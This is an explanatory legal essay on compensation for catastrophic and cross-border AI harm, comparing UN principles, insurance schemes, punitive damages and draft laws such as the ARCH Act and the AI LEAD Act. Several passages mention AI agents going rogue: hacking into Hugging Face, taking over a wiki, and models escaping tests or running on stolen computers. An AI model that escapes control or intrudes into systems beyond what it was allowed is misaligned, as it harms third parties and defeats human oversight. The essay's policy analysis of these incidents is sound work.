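The principles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of trade, monetary and social policy. For example, if a central bank raises interest rates and bankrupts borrowers abroad, the borrowers have no claim under the principles.

The wording excludes everything non-physical, not only economic policy. A lawyer for the victim of an AI intrusion could still argue that its purpose has nothing to do with hacking, and that altering data changes the physical state of a machine. The commentary to the 2001 articles is even stricter, because it requires the danger to arise from some physical quality of the activity. In its example of a weapons stockpile, it covers the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war. The table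 shows roughly where AI harms might fall.

| Harm in another country | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An escaped model shuts down a power grid and patients die | Probably, if software can have physical consequences at all |
| A model wipes a company's servers | Arguable, as damage to property |
| A model copies private records and leaves the originals intact | Probably not |
| An AI trading system sets off a market crash | Almost certainly not |
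| A criminal uses a model to design a pathogen | Doubtful, because the harm depends on a deliberate act |

The principles define damage to include death, injury, harm to property and the environment, and financial losses that follow from harm to people or property. For other lost income, the Commission says only that it would be reasonable to expect efforts to compensate the victim. Reasonable response costs also count as damage. This would help a victim whose main expense was investigation and repair, but only if the principles cover that kind of incident.

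Most of the known harm from AI agents so far would therefore fall outside the principles. A government using Principle 4 as a model for AI could write a wider definition into its own law, since nothing in the principles prevents this.

### How much harm, and whose activity?

Damage must also be "significant", which the Commission defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. It must be a real and objectively measurable detriment. The takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents might not qualify, but the cancellation of operations at a hospital probably would. The Commission accepts that the threshold depends partly on values and can change, as it has for air and water pollution. Unauthorised access to medical records might come to count as significant in itself, but the requirement of physical consequences would still be an obstacle.

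The operator is whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the incident happens. This depends on the facts, not on a job title. The term excludes employees but can include a parent company, a permit holder or a state. The developer is plainly the operator of an in-house test. When a deployer runs an agent on the developer's servers, both have some control, since the deployer gives the instructions and the developer can switch the model off.

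The definition of operator is harder to apply to models with published weights. Once someone else is running a copy, the developer no longer commands it, so the operator would be the user, who may be anonymous or unable to pay. If a model has escaped and is running on stolen computers, there may be no operator at all. Space law avoids this problem by fixing liability at launch. Under the 2006 text, a state may make another person liable "where appropriate", and the Commission mentions ability to pay as well as control. A legislature could therefore make the developer liable, but it would have to do so expressly.

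When several countries have authority over an activity, the 2001 articles treat the one where it takes place as the main state of origin. If an American company runs its model in a Malaysian data centre, the duties to authorise, assess and notify would fall mainly on Malaysia, which may know little about the model. Developing countries feared something similar after Bhopal. The principles partly address this fear by making the operator pay, but Malaysia would still have to arrange extra money if the operator could not.

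### A duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. They rely on the duty in human rights law to protect life and on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm.

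If they are right, a government that ignored the danger would be in breach and, under the law of state responsibility, would owe full reparation for any resulting harm, without the caps and exceptions that Principle 4 allows. That is a much stronger remedy than anything in the 2006 text, but it depends on showing that the government did too little, so a state that regulated sensibly would owe nothing if harm occurred anyway.

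Each step of the argument can also be challenged. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. China has never ratified the main global treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States maintains that the treaty does not oblige it to protect people outside its territory. Even if both countries accepted the duty, it would not determine whether they should license training, require insurance or ban some systems. The better-established duty of due diligence may be more useful for accidents short of extinction. A country harmed by an escaped model could ask why the state of origin had not required permission to train it, but it would first have to show that the harm resulted from the activity's physical consequences.

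### Would rival states agree to share the loss?

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what a cross-border compensation scheme for AI could borrow from vaccine injury programmes, nuclear liability, financial crisis measures and environmental agreements. Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly they require a response. Private insurance works best when the victims and their losses are easy to identify. For a nuclear accident, the state often has to back the insurers. A financial crisis requires governments to coordinate within days, while environmental damage builds up slowly and responses to it tend to be postponed.

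AI can produce harm of every one of these kinds, so no single scheme is a good model for all of it. At the small end, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but even his simple claim raised the question of which country's courts and law should decide it. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. At the other extreme, failures of military or nuclear systems could cause more damage than any single country could pay for.

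Tran thinks several features could carry over to AI, including strict liability, channelling and pooled compensation funds. Public money is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines and energy, which bring broad public benefits. It is less clear why taxpayers should underwrite a private AI company's risks. Victims in countries with weak courts and small insurance markets would also get less from a scheme that relied on private insurance.

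Tran's main doubt about a binding agreement is political. Governments treat AI as a race, and a state that thinks its security depends on winning has little reason to accept costs to benefit foreigners. In a crisis, governments are also tempted to act alone. Tran allows that a sudden disaster might briefly make cooperation more attractive, as financial crises have, but thinks the obstacles are serious enough that the paper proposes no particular institution.

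Rivalry makes agreement harder but does not always prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the space treaty during the Cold War. However, each was a likely victim as well as a launcher, whereas most countries at risk from AI have no frontier developer and so have nothing to offer in exchange.

Even without a treaty, a group of those countries with large markets could require foreign AI developers to accept strict liability and carry insurance before selling to their citizens, much as members of the oil convention require insurance from foreign tankers that use their ports. This would not apply to a developer that did no business there, or to an anonymous user running a copy of published weights.

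## Capped liability with compulsory insurance for AI developers

The UN principles recommend strict liability backed by insurance, but each government has to work out the details for a given hazard. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024), a researcher who now works for an AI insurer, proposes a scheme for frontier AI modeled on American nuclear law. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, regardless of fault. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it.

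### What counts as a Critical AI Occurrence

The scheme would apply only to what Trout calls a Critical AI Occurrence, an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. He leaves the exact test open. It might depend on the cost of the damage, on a particular technical failure, on the type of threat (a biological weapon, for instance) or on what the event affected, such as a power grid.

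Someone hurt in an accident that falls just short of this definition would have to prove fault, as happened at Three Mile Island under the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" test. Trout's version is wider because it includes near misses, but somebody has to decide what "easily could have" means. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did modest damage, but experts could argue for years about whether they easily could have caused a catastrophe, and a claim for ordinary repair costs would depend on the answer.

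Within this category, liability would be close to absolute. The developer could still plead that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it, but would lose most other defences. Trout's main reason is that developers can usually reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models become more autonomous and users understand less about how they work. He also invokes Fletcher's principle, since developers impose far more risk on strangers than strangers impose on them.

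Liability would also be exclusive, a strong form of channelling. If a hospital ran a model that caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the developer but not the hospital. Trout expects this to reduce litigation and to stop one accident from triggering many insurance policies, as American nuclear insurers also argue. However, exclusive liability would protect a deployer that had ignored the developer's safety instructions, unless the developer could later recover the money from the deployer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that exclusive regimes generally allow this. The report's 37 co-authors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

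### Does the cap weaken the incentive?

Trout argues that a liability cap well above an AI developer's assets does not favor the developer, because bankruptcy already limits what it pays. In Trout's view, requiring insurance up to that cap makes the developer bear more of the cost of harm than before.

The earlier example of a judgment-proof firm shows how far this is true. The firm owns 300 and is considering a run that would earn it 35. The run has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, or 3% if the firm spends 10 on precautions. Suppose an insurer can see whether the firm takes the precautions and charges a premium equal to its expected payout.

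| Arrangement | Cost to the firm of a careless run | Cost of a careful run | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | 15 | 19 | Runs without care |
| Cap of 800, fully insured | 40 | 34 | Runs with care |
| No cap, fully insured | 50 | 40 | Does not run |

The cap of 800 does better than unlimited liability without insurance because it leads the firm to take precautions. But the firm still goes ahead with a run that costs society 40 and earns 35. Trout's argument therefore holds for the level of care but not for the level of activity, and only full insurance gets both right.

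Trout thinks full insurance would be prohibitively expensive for a risk this large and uncertain. He suggests that raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. He gives no data for that figure, and by Shavell's reasoning doing less is the right response when a run costs more than it is worth. Trout's better argument is that frontier AI may bring large benefits to people other than its developers, and high premiums would put those benefits at risk.

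The argument also assumes that the cap exceeds what the developer could pay. That is true of a start-up, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars. A $200 billion cap could actually reduce its liability, so the cap would have to rise with the developer's wealth.

### Why make insurance compulsory?

Trout gives four reasons. The first is the judgment-proof problem. The second is a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the AI company that gets ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurance premium makes the company budget for an outsider's estimate of the danger before anything goes wrong, and insurers tend to charge extra when a risk is uncertain.

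The third reason is adverse selection. If insurance were voluntary, the developers most likely to face large claims would be the keenest to buy it, which would push up the price and drive careful developers away. Requiring all developers to buy it prevents this and spreads the risk more widely.

Finally, Trout expects insurers to act as private regulators. With few past disasters to learn from, they would have to model how one might happen and inspect developers to judge how likely it was. They would also advise developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Competition usually discourages insurers from doing this, because their research also helps rivals and a demanding insurer loses customers. Trout thinks insurers would have to pool their money to cover an AI catastrophe at all, as they did for nuclear power, so they would not be competing. Developers also could not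 avoid the insurers' demands by going uninsured, because insurance would be compulsory.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can also make policyholders less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts more than offset this effect. He concludes that they have the most room to do so where policyholders had poor incentives to begin with, particularly for catastrophes that hurt people other than the policyholder's own customers.

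The strongest evidence against relying on insurers comes from cybersecurity. In 2012 the American government hoped that cyber insurers would find out which protections worked and reward companies for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, report that the market grew but did little for security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its defences saves little or nothing. They rely on long questionnaires, which may show that a company encrypts its data but not how well. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

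*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers will find it even harder to reduce risk from AI. Companies need not report most AI incidents, so insurers have little data on them. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, and brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light. Insurers also sometimes reduce a customer's liability without reducing the risk. After a cyberattack, the lawyers an insurer provides may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, because a claimant could use the record in court. The insurer then never learns what would have prevented the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests.

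Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could test a model by attacking it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor. Trout adds that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's business, so they can discourage excessive activity even when they don't make the company more careful. He also thinks no-fault liability would give lawyers less reason to suppress evidence.

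Trout's nuclear evidence is less convincing. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious reactor incident would occur about once in 400 years of operation, which was much closer to the actual rate than a government report's estimate of once in 20,000. But estimating a danger accurately doesn't reduce it, and American nuclear liability premiums do little to reward safer operators. Trout also cites a 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after employers became liable without fault. Better machinery and safety practices produced that fall, and he credits insurers' engineers with encouraging them, but it is hard to say how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

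Both sides may be right about the markets they describe. Schwarcz and Wolff studied insurers competing for thousands of customers, whereas Trout wants a single specialist insurer to cover a few developers, who could not switch to another. He agrees that broadly requiring ordinary insurance would achieve little, and recommends requiring cover only for catastrophes. Cyber insurance is therefore weak evidence against his plan, but there is no example of liability insurers improving the safety of a technology as new and fast-moving as AI. The plan would also need insurers willing to sell the cover.

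### The insurance market in 2026

So far, many insurers have sought to stop covering AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers had filed that year to exclude them. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley, though AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was used.

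Much of the remaining cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Nobody has priced this risk, and a business may find out whether it has cover only when it claims. Even a victim's own cyber policy may not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face if the policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, since a rogue agent is neither.

A few specialists do sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Allen gives these limits:

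| Cover | Limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy for emerging AI risks, reported in October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million per customer |

OpenAI's $300 million is 0.15% of the $200 billion that Trout mentioned as a possible cap. It is also too little to cover ordinary litigation as large as the copyright case that Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive adds little outside money and no independent check, so Trout would not let developers use one to meet an insurance requirement.

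Insurers hesitate to offer cover partly because many losses could occur at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce thousands of claims from unrelated businesses. Trout and colleagues think businesses using AI agents could still buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less concerned and expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance, which took about 20 years.

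### What CSIS proposed in September 2026

Allen fears that companies will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it, and he makes four recommendations.

1. Build a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine ones voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and Congress would make them report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. Bring state and federal officials together to recommend limits on the exclusions, map the gaps in cover and set a date by which insurers must say whether each type of policy covers AI.
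3. Prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. AI companies and their insurers would bear roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would add some tens of billions, and the government would pay above that.
4. License independent organisations to verify AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers can tell safe customers from dangerous ones.

The database is the easiest to defend, since Trout and colleagues also want one and Schwarcz and Wolff would make reporting compulsory. The US Treasury could gather estimates of insurers' losses even before a disaster. Each year, under the American terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* presents this exercise as a model for AI.

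The backstop resembles Price-Anderson. (Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, also proposes three layers, but his industry pool would cover frequent smaller losses.) Allen prefers the Price-Anderson model to that of the terrorism programme, which Trout and colleagues consider a subsidy that has encouraged carelessness. He concedes that the nuclear comparison is limited. A reactor accident happens in one known place, while a faulty model could do damage through thousands of businesses in every industry. Congress would therefore have to define in advance which events qualify, to avoid disputes like the one that followed the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a $1.4 billion loss fell under an exclusion for acts of war.

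The sharpest objection to the last recommendation comes from Weil, who argues that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, he favours compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges the danger loses its own money. Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The share ban removes one conflict of interest, but verifiers still depend on developers for their fees. Fathom, the non-profit that devised this model of verification, paid for Allen's report.

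None of the four recommendations would make anyone liable without fault. Liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, so an injured third party who cannot prove negligence gets nothing, however large the federal backstop. Trout's proposal addresses this by also changing the liability rule.

### An insurer owned by the developers

If ordinary insurers will not cover catastrophes, developers could insure one another. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit company owned by its policyholders. Each developer would pay a premium based on its activity and riskiness, and no single developer would control the board. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), adds that the mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. All three authors have ties to AIUC, which sells AI insurance,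 though Trout did his earlier research before joining.

Mutuals have a long record of reducing the risks they insure. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, recounts that America's first fire insurance mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. The closest model for AI developers is NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, which requires its members to accept inspection by their peers. Like nuclear operators, AI developers have reason to care about their rivals' safety, because one disaster could turn the public against the whole industry.

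The government would have to tolerate some cooperation between competitors. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a US statute, already exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but does not allow boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer. If the companies would not form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government require catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. He expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would, which gives them a reason to form one first.

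Another way to encourage a mutual is to make developers share any liability that a bankrupt rival could not pay, as in a scheme described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025). They would then have a reason to watch one another and might set up a mutual for protection, as many large American law firms have.

An AI mutual might not work as well as NEIL. It would have very few members. If five developers shared a loss of $100 billion equally, each would owe $20 billion, which could bankrupt the smaller ones. AI developers also compete with each other, and may not want a rival's engineers examining an unreleased model. They may also have less incentive to be careful than nuclear operators, who can lose their own reactors in an accident, because an AI model can cause a disaster elsewhere without being damaged itself.

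Investors could provide some extra money through catastrophe bonds. They hand over the money in advance, so it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. They earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. But these bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also know much less about the danger than the developer, so somebody would still have to assess it for them.

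### Punitive damages for losses too large to pay

Some possible losses exceed what developers, insurers and investors could pay together. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Ordinary damages would exhaust the developer's assets and any plausible insurance, which is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. Liability could not operate at all after human extinction, because no plaintiffs or defendants would remain.

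Weil proposes charging companies for such disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. These are damages beyond the victim's loss, which courts usually award to punish outrageous behaviour. Weil would have courts award them even when the company acted without malice, if an accident it can pay for reveals a risk of one too large for it to cover. For example, a model might escape from a test and disrupt some hospitals before engineers stop it.

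Suppose that training a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 million, but the developer could never pay $10 trillion and so ignores most of it. Suppose that training also carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. If the developer must pay an extra $1 billion in damages for that accident, its expected extra payment is $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. In general, if *p* is the chance of a catastrophe costing *L*, and *q* is the chance of the smaller accident, the extra damages should be *pL*/*q*.

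To set the award, a court would have to estimate the probabilities of both the catastrophe and the smaller accident. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the right award would be $10 billion, and if it were one in 10 million, $100 million. Experts disagree by far more than that. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely from case to case. He also doubts that suitable smaller accidents will be easy to find. The choice of accident matters because a developer could cut its expected bill by preventing the small accidents without reducing the chance of catastrophe. If it halved *q* and the award stayed at $1 billion, its expected bill would fall by $5 million.

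The next difficulty is the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's damages would be acceptable. If the smaller accident did $20 million of harm, Weil's extra $1 billion would be 50 times as much. In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's award reflects such harm, most of which has not happened. Trout calls the award an unprecedented use of punitive damages that would require a major change across tort law.

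The developer must also be able to pay the extra damages. Anthropic's copyright settlement suggests that a leading company could pay $1 billion, though a small one could not. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the award would have to be $100 billion. The judgment-proof problem would then return, and it would be worst for the most dangerous models. Courts could award smaller sums for more frequent accidents, such as $10 billion for one with a one-in-ten chance, but these milder accidents are likely to be weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Insurance would not easily cover the shortfall either, because some states, including California and New York, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

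### The state as last insurer

Trout instead proposes that the government insure these risks and charge developers a fee before any training run above a set amount of computing power. The fee would depend on the danger, and at the odds in the example it would be $10 million. Developers would pay the same on average under Weil's scheme, but Trout's fee is a known sum paid at the start, which avoids both the solvency and the due process problems. Trout argues that the government already insures such risks in effect, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so it might as well charge for doing so.

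A government agency would estimate how costly each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey would estimate how likely each one is. Respondents would include independent experts and the developers, who know most about their models but want low fees. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents put the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 when the group had predicted that only 15% would, those respondents earn a bonus. In theory, honesty is each person's best strategy as long as most of the others are honest. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, and fine respondents who collude.

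Surveying experts is probably better than asking juries to guess, because the same experts would assess every developer by the same method. But the method rewards people for saying what they believe, and their beliefs could still be wrong by a factor of 100. Nobody could check them, because there is no record of past catastrophes. The fee could also repeat a mistake that Trout identifies in nuclear law, where the government charged for its guarantee according to a reactor's power and so gave operators no reason to take more care. He recommends tying the AI fee to computing power. Unless the survey also distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, the fee would discourage large training runs without rewarding safer ones.

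Trout would spend some of the money on safety research and let developers help choose the projects. The government would add more to a project that several developers support than to one with a single large backer. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one company gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four companies give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

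Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, so for that risk the programme's fee would in effect be a tax on dangerous training runs rather than an insurance premium.

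## Strict liability for AI in draft and enacted law

Lawmakers have drafted simpler schemes than Trout's, and most keep some version of fault. No American legislature appears to have enacted strict liability for frontier AI. The European Union considered it in 2020 but settled on product liability. The most detailed strict-liability text is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It has no force until a state adopts it.

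### Whom the ARCH Act covers

The ARCH Act declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide whether the common-law doctrine fits AI. A developer would be liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes, even if no one was at fault. Liability does not require a release, so the Act would also cover a model that escaped from an in-house test.

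Under the bill, a company counts as a frontier AI developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of thought, such as language and planning, and could cause harm on the scale the bill calls catastrophic. The bill puts 10²⁶ in brackets so that each state can choose its own number. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶.

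The computing threshold therefore applies to the company rather than to the model that does the damage. In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute describes the threshold as applying to the model. Suppose a company once trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and later trains a smaller one with 2 × 10²⁵ that shuts down a power grid. The company would be liable under the bill, but not under the summary's description of it. A rival that had never crossed the threshold would not be liable under the bill for an equally dangerous model. More such models will fall outside the bill if developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing power.

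Anyone who manages a developer's training or releases day to day also counts as a developer, but a passive investor or lender does not. A parent company that runs the training or releases could not escape liability by placing them in a subsidiary with few assets.

### The hundredth death

Strict liability applies only if the harm reaches one of four levels:

- the deaths of 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
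- more than $1 billion of damage to property
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would severely weaken the state's security, economy, public health or safety

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. Property damage also adds up over 12 months.

A threshold like this makes each victim's rights depend on what happened to other people. If a model's attack destroys $1.01 billion of property, the developer is liable for all of it without proof of negligence or a defect, but if it destroys $990 million, the owners have to prove one or the other. To benefit from the strict rule, a shopkeeper with $50,000 of damage would have to show that other people lost the rest of the billion and that the same developer's models caused those losses.

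Adding up deaths over a year could also extend strict liability to cases that few people would call a catastrophe. If a court found that a developer's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in 12 months, strict liability would apply, even though each death was a separate event. But the first family to sue would have to prove that the chatbots caused 99 other deaths as well as their relative's.

The infrastructure category has no numerical threshold, so its scope would depend largely on what courts consider "significant". It is also the only category that could cover a large loss without injuries or damaged property. A stock market crash set off by an AI trading system might qualify as a threat to economic stability, but the theft of a million private records probably would not.

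The intrusion into Hugging Face reached none of these levels. For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute offers a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which classes frontier models as products even if customers only use them online. Victims would have to show a defect, and the court would consider whether people could monitor and stop the model in practice and whether the developer's safety measures and testing were reasonable. Those questions are very close to the ones in a negligence case. The bill makes them easier to answer by requiring developers to keep test results and logs for six years and letting courts draw conclusions against developers that cannot produce them. Even so, a research prototype that OpenAI never released might fall outside product liability.

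### Deployers, misuse and published weights

When several frontier developers contributed to a model, the ARCH Act makes each of them liable to victims for the whole loss. Suppose one company trains a base model, another gives it hacking skills, and the resulting model causes $10 billion of damage. A court finds the second company 70% responsible, but that company can pay only $2 billion. The first company then owes the other $8 billion, although its own share was $3 billion.

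Deployers, distributors, cloud companies, end users and universities are not liable under the Act unless they are under the same management as the developer. This resembles the channelling in nuclear law but is much looser, because the Act leaves other claims intact. Victims could still sue a hospital for negligent use of a model, whereas Trout's exclusive liability would block that suit. The looser rule gives deployers a reason to be careful, but it loses most of the savings that channelling is supposed to bring.

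The ARCH Act lists no defences and rules out the argument that the AI acted on its own. But it does not settle whether developers are liable when a criminal deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The institute evidently wants them to be, since its summary gives help with a bioweapon as the leading example of catastrophic harm. A developer would argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths, and a court would have to apply ordinary rules of causation. A legislature that wants developers to pay for misuse would do better to say so in the text.

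A special rule covers published weights. For five years after release, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative of the model. The general rule has no time limit and does not require foreseeability, so the special rule adds almost nothing if both apply to published weights. If the special rule replaces the general one, a developer can reduce its liability by publishing the weights, even though it can then no longer correct or withdraw the model.

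The five-year limit is defensible, since a model that was once the most capable in the world may by then add little to what newer models can do. The foreseeability condition is harder to justify, because it brings back part of the inquiry that strict liability is meant to avoid, and does so for the releases that are hardest to undo. The rule also uses the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines.

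Finally, the Act voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer. The institute objects that developers use their contracts to pass liability to business customers, who can do little to test or repair a model. Read literally, the provision would also void the developer's own liability insurance, because a liability insurer promises to indemnify and defend the developer. The institute surely did not intend that, and a court would probably reject that reading, but insurers may not want to take the risk. The companion bill avoids the problem by voiding only promises made by companies in the model's value chain, such as distributors and deployers.

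### No cap, no insurance and no fund

The ARCH Act does not cap liability, require insurance or set up a compensation fund. It determines who must pay but does not ensure that they can. In the running example, a firm with 300 in assets went ahead and skipped the precautions when it had unlimited liability and no insurance.

If a disaster killed 10,000 people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the developer would owe $100 billion. Alphabet might survive that, but many smaller developers would go bankrupt and leave most victims unpaid. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would cover 0.3% of the damages. A state could require insurance without capping liability, so the lack of a cap doesn't explain why developers don't have to insure. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where critical infrastructure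 is involved, but these would punish the developer without compensating anyone.

The Act would apply as long as the model was available in the state that passed it, even if every victim lived elsewhere. One large state could therefore in effect set the rule for much of the country, and developers would almost certainly challenge this as unconstitutional.

### How strict are the American bills?

Members of Congress have put forward several liability proposals since 2025. The table lists what each would require a claimant to show about the developer, besides the harm and its cause. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

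| Proposal | What else the claimant must show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | A defect, a lack of reasonable care or a broken warranty | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not enacted |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Much the same | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | No reasonable safeguards, and actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack | Announced in September 2026, not enacted |
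| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Nothing more | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Paul Ohm's recommendation | Nothing more, if someone died or was seriously injured | Senate testimony, September 2026 |

The strict liability section of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) makes a developer liable even if it "exercised all possible care", but the claimant must first prove that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Senator Hawley compared this to parents' right to sue the maker when a defective toy car injures their child. The comparison is accurate, and it also shows the bill's limit, because parents cannot sue over a toy that was not defective.

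A claimant who alleges a design defect normally has to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. That may be impossible if nobody knows how to build a safer model with the same abilities. But the bill doesn't require an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and it lets a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule works in much the same way.

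The AI LEAD Act is otherwise more generous to victims than the ARCH Act. It sets no minimum level of harm and covers financial and reputational injury. It also addresses the judgment-proof problem by letting the victim make the deployer pay if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This helps the victim, but it shifts the loss to a business that may have done nothing wrong and may be no richer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, states could keep stronger protections, and victims could sue over harm from before the law took effect.

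Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is similar. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes its claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, with the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs.

Hawley's newer bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, would not impose strict liability. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is hard to use against rogue agents because it requires intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and that an agent's operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the developer as liable for reckless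 design, which would be harder to prove. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. A case against it would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in negligence.

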